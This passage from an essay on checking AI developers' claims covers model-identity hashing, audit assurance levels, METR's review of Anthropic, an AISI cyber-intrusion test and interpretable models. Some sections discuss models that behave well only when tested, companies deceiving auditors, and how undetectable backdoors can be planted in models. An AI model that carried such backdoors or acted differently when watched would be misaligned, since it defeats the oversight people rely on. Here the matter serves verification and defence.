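All of these checks except the review require the same model that the company tested, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have it. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today. If a replication gives a different score, nobody knows whether the original result was wrong or the model had changed.

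Makers of operating systems deal with this problem by publishing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and making a second file with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. Audrey Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes that AI companies do the following:

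1. Put a hash of each deployed model in its name, and make it possible to run the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. Run the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement of what ran there. The record includes complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. Place an identical copy of the model in escrow, for release on a schedule fixed in advance. The trigger could be that public models have already overtaken it in every area of risk.

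After the release, anyone can compute the hash and replay the transcripts, but that could be long after the hospital had to decide whether to buy the assistant. Tang therefore suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before release. If y is the model's output for input x, the company publishes x, y, the hash of the weights, and a proof that weights with this hash produce y from x. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so this is more practical for spot checks than for every reply.

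Tang's scheme would settle most disputes about identity if the hash covers the standing instructions and filters as well as the weights. It is weaker at showing that the record is complete. A signed transcript proves that a run took place, but not that it was the only one, so a company could record 20 runs and publish only the best. Registering every run with an outsider before it starts would prevent this.

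A statistical signature is an easier way to check whether the audited model is the same as the public one. Auditors send the same prompts to both and compare the replies. This catches large changes, but a change that affects one reply in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 prompts.

### Access, publication and money

Replication often requires more access than ordinary customers have. To find out what a model could do for somebody who got past its filters, testers need a version without them, and companies use some models only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information can't solve this, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see those details under strict conditions, such as on the company's premises or on monitored devices.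 The company should also be unable to see the tests, since it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try software that protects both sides' secrets in such tests, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

Outsiders also have to be free to publish what they find. If a company can block unfavourable findings, the published results will be skewed in its favour even if each one is correct. Payment can also skew results, because an auditor who finds fault may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason,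 auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much they can rule out, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their January 2026 estimates. They stress that the costs are very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible |
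|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors send questions to several versions of one system. They can read the model's written reasoning, see the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and switch off its filters. The company supplies limited non-public information about the system and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors also run their own private tests for dangerous abilities. They mostly trust the company's statements, so they could miss an undisclosed model, deliberate concealment, or an ability that takes skill to elicit.

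AAL-2 gives auditors samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, some of the training data, and information about past incidents. They can remove every safeguard and interview staff in several departments. They also re-run a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results if the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors.

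At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the internals of every model, all the training data, and internal messages about safety and security. They may examine any system or decision, and check computing records for undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. A company could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Several independent teams check the same claims, using logs that reveal tampering and chips that attest to what they run. They destroy some of the chips to look for hidden changes, make unannounced inspections, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms-control treaties, and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need AAL-4.

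The paper recommends AAL-1 for all advanced general-purpose AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure against AI risks, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The levels are still useful because the paper lists what each one would miss.

The higher levels mainly rule out deception by the company, which is a different problem from a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Auditors at AAL-4 could be certain that they had the right model and every record and still measure a failure rate far below the rate in actual use. The scheme partly addresses this by having auditors look for hidden abilities from AAL-2 onwards and study the models' internals extensively at AAL-3.

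An audit also goes out of date, because a company may change the model, its filters or its instructions within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, a review of each major release when it happens, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour.

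### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough recent review of a developer's claims examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

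METR read both the public and private versions. From figures in the private version, it calculated that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was accurate for that indicator but understated what Anthropic considered plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

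METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

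The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of it, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. METR says this may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

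Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule that out, but nobody could have done so from outside.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its stated aim was to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they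 can see how much they are taking on trust.

Mowshowitz reads the assessment as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give at least some outsiders the full report.

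Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in cases noted in the report. Evidence about the speed of research may be harder to publish, because it also shows how to do research faster.

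### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay responds to a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit.

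Money is less of a concern here because METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. In May and November, METR published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is decent evidence that friendships did not determine its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. None of this resolves the concern about authority, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, can return only if the company it assesses allows it.

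EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, which has kept the power to require redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is a problem for the November assessment, for example, because a second team would need the same access.

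Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a conclusion close to METR's. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did not concede that its existing models had met the threshold.

### A government test with a mistake in it

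The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own tests instead of reviewing a developer's evidence. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

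GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attacks give a 95% lower confidence limit of 78% on the success rate against this network in this set-up. They don't show what share of real companies' networks the model could break into.

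AISI also disclosed that an error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The network had no active defenders, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. Because of the error, the runs can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have got in from the intended starting point. The error affects the comparison between models less, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed. The obvious remedy is to correct the error and run the test again. Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, so repeating them would be affordable.

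The disclosure is useful because outsiders had little chance of finding the error. To repeat the test, they would need both the network and a version of Astra without safeguards, and publishing either would be unwise. AISI can also expect some readers to miss the qualifications. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, contains none of them, although the summary below it mentions that the safeguards were off.

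AISI believes its result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. This agreement is stronger than a re-run of OpenAI's tests would have provided, because AISI used a test that OpenAI had not designed. The comparison so far covers only one developer, but AISI expects to test models from others.

### From permission to obligation

METR and AISI both depended on a developer's cooperation, but the European Commission can now demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It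 can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers solve the problem of revocable access, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to test every model before release. A legal right to inspect a model is also of little use without expert staff to evaluate it.

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in autumn 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has since engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as well as METR. Under a pledge to use an outside evaluator, the company can still choose the evaluator, how much the evaluator sees and what is published.

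Brundage and colleagues propose a standards body for AI auditing. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, and insurers could state more clearly which AI risks they cover, which would give companies a financial reason to submit to an audit. Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith would also matter, because some of their tests might breach a company's terms of use.

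### Are there claims to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

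Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists than auditors. They would form their own hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, since public documents are the main way competitors learn about each other's safety methods. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which is difficult when an evaluator publishes only a verdict.

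Supporters of audits would say that auditors don't need to wait for precise claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and to judge the company's practices against outside standards as well as its own statements. This partly answers the objection, since it works well for information security, where good standards exist. But Cotra's complaint is that nobody has such standards for loss of control.

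Secrecy is another difficulty. Anthropic argues that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, and that evaluators with deep access can share evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. In a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, the evaluators published their methods but not their prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as its authors. A reader could hardly do that with the November assessment, which came out six weeks after Cotra's essay.

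METR could compare the claim it checked in that assessment, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the data. But the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmark scores, because there is no agreed definition of "twice as fast" for AI research. Anthropic had stated a threshold without defining the quantity precisely enough to tell which side of it the company was on, so the claim is not the counterexample to Cotra that it first seems to be. An auditor of the medical assistant would have an easier job, since doctors can agree in advance on how to define an overdose and then count the cases.

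## Claims that a model is transparent because of its mathematical form

An auditor can count how often an AI medical assistant recommends an overdose without knowing how the assistant works. Some researchers would prefer models that people can check by reading. They argue that a short equation or a small set of rules is transparent because of its form, since anyone who reads it knows exactly what it will do. This is true of a small enough model, and it can make verification much easier. But people also make the argument for models that nobody could read in practice, or to support claims that reading the model could not settle.

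### Rules that fit on a card

The best case for readable models comes from decisions about people. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates, for US courts, how likely someone is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares it with a model that has only three rules:

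1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everybody else, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had about the same rates of true and false alarms as COMPAS.

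A program called CORELS found these rules. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, another rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but theorems let CORELS rule out most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for the Broward data, and proved it was the best, in under a minute.

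Rudin's other example is a score for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for each of the following: at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and release at age 18 to 24. Release at 40 or over subtracts a point. The risks printed on the card match a simple formula in the total score s:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)).

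A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%.

Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, although many people assume they must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Simple models that need fewer entries also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

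Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. A judge might reasonably object to that, and would have had trouble discovering it in a secret formula. But checking how often the predictions come true took arrest records, and the rules might be less accurate in another county. So people can verify what the model will predict by reading it, but they still need to test claims about its accuracy.

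Rudin's evidence also comes mostly from problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs. Nobody has a short list of rules that can answer patients' questions. Researchers have therefore tried to make neural networks themselves more readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, lists two such attempts under interpretability by design: networks built from curves and networks whose weights are mostly zero.

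### Networks built from curves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, propose Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which each connection applies a learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and each unit only adds. The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, equals

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( Σ φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

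where the inner sum runs over the n inputs, the outer sum has 2n + 1 terms, and every Φ and φ is a function of one variable. Multiplication is a simple example, since x·y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which needs only sums and squares.

The theorem has limited practical use because its curves can be too jagged for any training program to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore use more layers and units than the theorem does, and rely on most functions in science being smooth and built from simple parts. Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces. After training, a researcher can remove the connections that matter least, look at the remaining curves, and replace each with a familiar function, such as a square or a sine, to get a formula. Liu and colleagues report that KANs helped rediscover known results in knot theory and physics, and they limit their claims about accuracy and interpretability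 to small scientific problems.

A formula obtained this way is a new model that approximates the network. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) applies a KAN to galaxy clusters and reports that simple functions reproduced more than 99% of the variance of every active node. A fit this good still allows a typical error of up to a tenth of the node's normal spread, and such errors can grow from layer to layer. So the complete formula needs its own test on held-out cases.

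The choice of function also matters outside the training range. For x between −1 and 1, sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01, so a researcher could reasonably choose either. At x = 5, however, sin(x) is about −0.96 and the polynomial is about −15.8, so at most one of the two formulas can be correct there, although both are easy to read.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, classify systems like this, which people can understand but nobody has fully validated, as useful for exploration but unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. KANs may not be very easy to understand either. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) notes that their complex transformations create their own difficulties, and that versions for time series remain less user-friendly than simpler models.

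### Language models with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary language model, each unit connects to thousands of others, and a single concept may be spread over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to use far fewer connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

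The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One early unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that type from the opening mark.

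The most convincing result is a prediction about behaviour that could have turned out false. Gao and colleagues worked out from a model's weights that it decides how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

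Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. The researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each task took them about a day.

Later evaluations are mixed. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But the search for circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task that required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 parts got more than 95% of cases right, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule.

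Drori also studied sentences with two names in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits were small and readable but did not describe what the model does. Drori blames the method of finding circuits, not sparse training.

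In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand single weights. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%.

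On held-out text, rules passed reliably for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps a lot, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short description that holds up. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Testing on held-out text made a large difference. In the ordinary model that scored 0.4%, rules for 12% of the weights had passed on the text used to write them.

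Removing weights after training seems to help less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers and then retrained them to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuit behind a typical decision did not shrink. In the main classifier, it contained about 15% of the network's 74,160 parts before pruning and slightly more afterward. This doesn't conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who trained their models to be sparse from the start. But the number of zero weights alone is poor evidence that a model makes decisions in a simpler way.

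### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

Decision trees are among the models that people most often call transparent. A tree applies a test to the input, and each outcome leads to another test or to a result. In 2022, Caglar Aytekin showed how to rewrite any ReLU network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs.

The two-input network from the discussion of verifiers, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), becomes a tree with four branches:

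| Is x1 + x2 positive? | Is x1 − x2 positive? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | y = 2·x1 |
| Yes | No | y = x1 + x2 |
| No | Yes | y = x1 − x2 |
| No | No | y = 0 |

Each ReLU unit adds one question, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2^100 branches, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Reading them all at one branch per second would take about 4 × 10^22 years. In some networks, inputs can reach far fewer branches. With five inputs and all 100 units in a single layer, at most about 79 million branches can be reached. With 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 can be.

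Someone who cares about a single decision needs to follow only one branch, which has 100 questions. But each question is whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and for a small colour image that sum can have 3,072 terms, so even one branch is unreadable.

Being a decision tree is not enough to make a model transparent, because every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree, and ReLU networks are clearly not all transparent. People can read Rudin's model because it has only three rules, about age, sex and prior offences, not because of its mathematical form.

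### Short equations with unclear inputs

A model can be short and still hard to understand. Zachary Lipton pointed out in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" that a linear model, which simply adds up weighted inputs, is only as clear as its inputs. In one of his examples, a model predicts the risk of flu partly from whether a person has been vaccinated. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so if the model leaves out these factors, vaccination can appear to raise the risk. Anyone can read the weight, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the vaccine causes flu.

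The arrest score has a similar problem. It counts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Two people who behave identically in different neighbourhoods can therefore get different scores. The outcome it predicts is also an arrest, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that it measures criminal behaviour.

The problem is worse for models that process language. Some of the chatbot filters in the verification competition receive 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence. Developers could replace such a filter with an equation that uses only two of these numbers, but readers would learn little from it because they would have to understand the language model to know what the numbers mean.

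*The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) makes an even broader claim about form, stating "We know how LLMs work: they associate words in a vast vector space". This is a fair outline of the mathematics of large language models, but it applies equally to a safe assistant and a dangerous one. Salvaggio accepts that much inside the models remains unexplained, and uses "transparency" to mean disclosure of the training data, standing instructions and design decisions.

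### Which questions have quick answers

A model's mathematical form has a precise effect on how long a computer takes to answer questions about it. Suppose a triage model calls a doctor when a patient scores at least 4 points. Chest pain counts for 3 points, breathlessness for 2, being over 60 for 2 and smoking for 1. A patient over 60 who has chest pain but is not breathless and does not smoke scores 5.

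To check whether age and chest pain are enough to guarantee a call, a program sets every other input to whatever lowers the score most. The total is still 5, so they are enough. To find the smallest number of changes that would cancel the call, the program starts with the input that lowers the score most. Without chest pain the total is 2, so one change is enough. Both methods stay fast with thousands of inputs.

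Such questions are also easy to answer for decision trees. A program can follow every branch consistent with the known facts and check whether they all lead to the same result. To find the fewest changes that would reverse the result, it counts how many inputs would have to differ to reach each branch with the opposite result, and takes the smallest number.

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no inputs: linear models, decision trees and ReLU networks. In the table, "hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

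| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest changes that would reverse the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Fast | Hard | Probably harder still |
| How many possible inputs get a "yes"? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

The first two rows support the usual view that linear models and trees are easier to explain than networks. The difficulty for networks is closely related to the NP-completeness of verification. The other two rows are more surprising, starting with the fact that finding the shortest complete reason for a decision is hard even for a tree. Counting is easy for a tree, because a branch that tests d of the n inputs covers 2^(n−d) cases, but counting for a linear model is hard in general. It is not hard when the weights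 are small whole numbers, as in the triage score, where 9 of the 16 possible patients get a call.

"Fast" here means fast relative to the size of the model. Rewriting a 100-unit network as a tree therefore does not help if the tree has 10^30 branches, because even a fast method would have to go through them.

### What people do with a model they can read

People may not use a readable form well, even though a computer can use it to answer questions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same flats and nearly always the same predictions, so any difference in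 behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and were then tested on twelve others. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were clearly best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. Adjusting the model's predictions made them less accurate, because on ordinary flats the model was more accurate than they were.

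The last two flats were chosen to expose a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and so overpriced flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't, even though the figure that caused the mistake was on their screen. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also estimated the price less accurately, and people with no model did better than people with one.

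A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave very similar results. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the unusual flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail probably distracted people from the flat itself.

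The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and the findings about mistakes depend on two unusual flats. An engineer who spends a week with the model would probably notice the price it assigns to a bathroom. But many people who use a risk score at work are more like the participants than the engineer. If developers want users to catch a model's errors, warning them about unusual cases may help more than showing them the weights, and developers should test whichever they choose.

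### A backdoor that full access cannot reveal

Inspectors may also face a developer who wants to deceive them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key to it. The key would let the company make tiny changes to any application so that the model gives whichever answer the company wants.

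Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program, given either an honest model or a backdoored one, can tell which it was given noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that a dishonest company can put such a backdoor in any model if the customer can only send the model inputs and see its answers. They also prove that, without the backdoor's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

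The other result, which is more relevant to transparency, is that for some kinds of model the backdoor stays undetectable even if the bank has every weight, the full design and all the training data. These models have a single hidden layer with weights drawn at random by the training program, and only the final layer learns from data. Such a model is a weighted sum of simple functions, and its equation fits on one line. A model can therefore have a short equation in which every number is visible and still contain a backdoor that no practical inspection will find.

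The theorem also limits the verifiers described earlier. For nearly all honest models of this kind, a fast and sound verifier must fail to prove that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. A sound verifier can never prove this for a model with the backdoor, because small changes do alter that model's answer. If a fast and sound verifier could prove it for more than a small fraction of honest models, its results would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

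The theorem applies to a skilled and dishonest trainer, and the proof with full access does not cover networks whose layers are all trained, such as language models. GPT-6 Astra's success in identifying a backdoored language model from its weights is consistent with the theorem, because nobody had designed that backdoor to be undetectable in this sense. A model with an undetectable backdoor must also be about as accurate on normal loan applications as one without a backdoor, so testing it on a random sample still measures its normal error rate, though not how it treats altered applications.

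Like most results in cryptography, the proofs assume that certain problems are hard. The result for banks that can only query the model assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The main result with full access assumes that no efficient program can find approximately the shortest step between two points of an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A version for ReLU networks assumes instead that it is hard to find a pattern hidden in random data.

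In late 2026, Anthropic brought new scrutiny to these assumptions with four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results found by an internal version of Claude. One describes a much faster way for a future quantum computer to attack certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on the main unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its results strengthen the case for them. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

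The backdoor theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices, without the extra structure, are hard, and it concerns inspectors with ordinary computers. The published attack therefore doesn't undermine it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also found cryptographic weaknesses that they have not described. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the companies haven't named the affected algorithms but say the new US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Some of those standards use structured lattices. A fast attack on all lattices would break these too, so the undisclosed weaknesses probably don't include such an attack. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the lattice assumption still holds, but it has never been proved, and AI is now finding new attacks quickly.

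Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them correctly. The bank could also average the model's answers over several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, which blocks backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise. Too much noise would make the model useless, and a company that knew how much the bank would add could design the backdoor to survive it. Proof of how the company trained the model is the stronger defence, but it is expensive and hard to extend to cases where the bank is also paying for the company's expertise.

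### What a readable form makes easier

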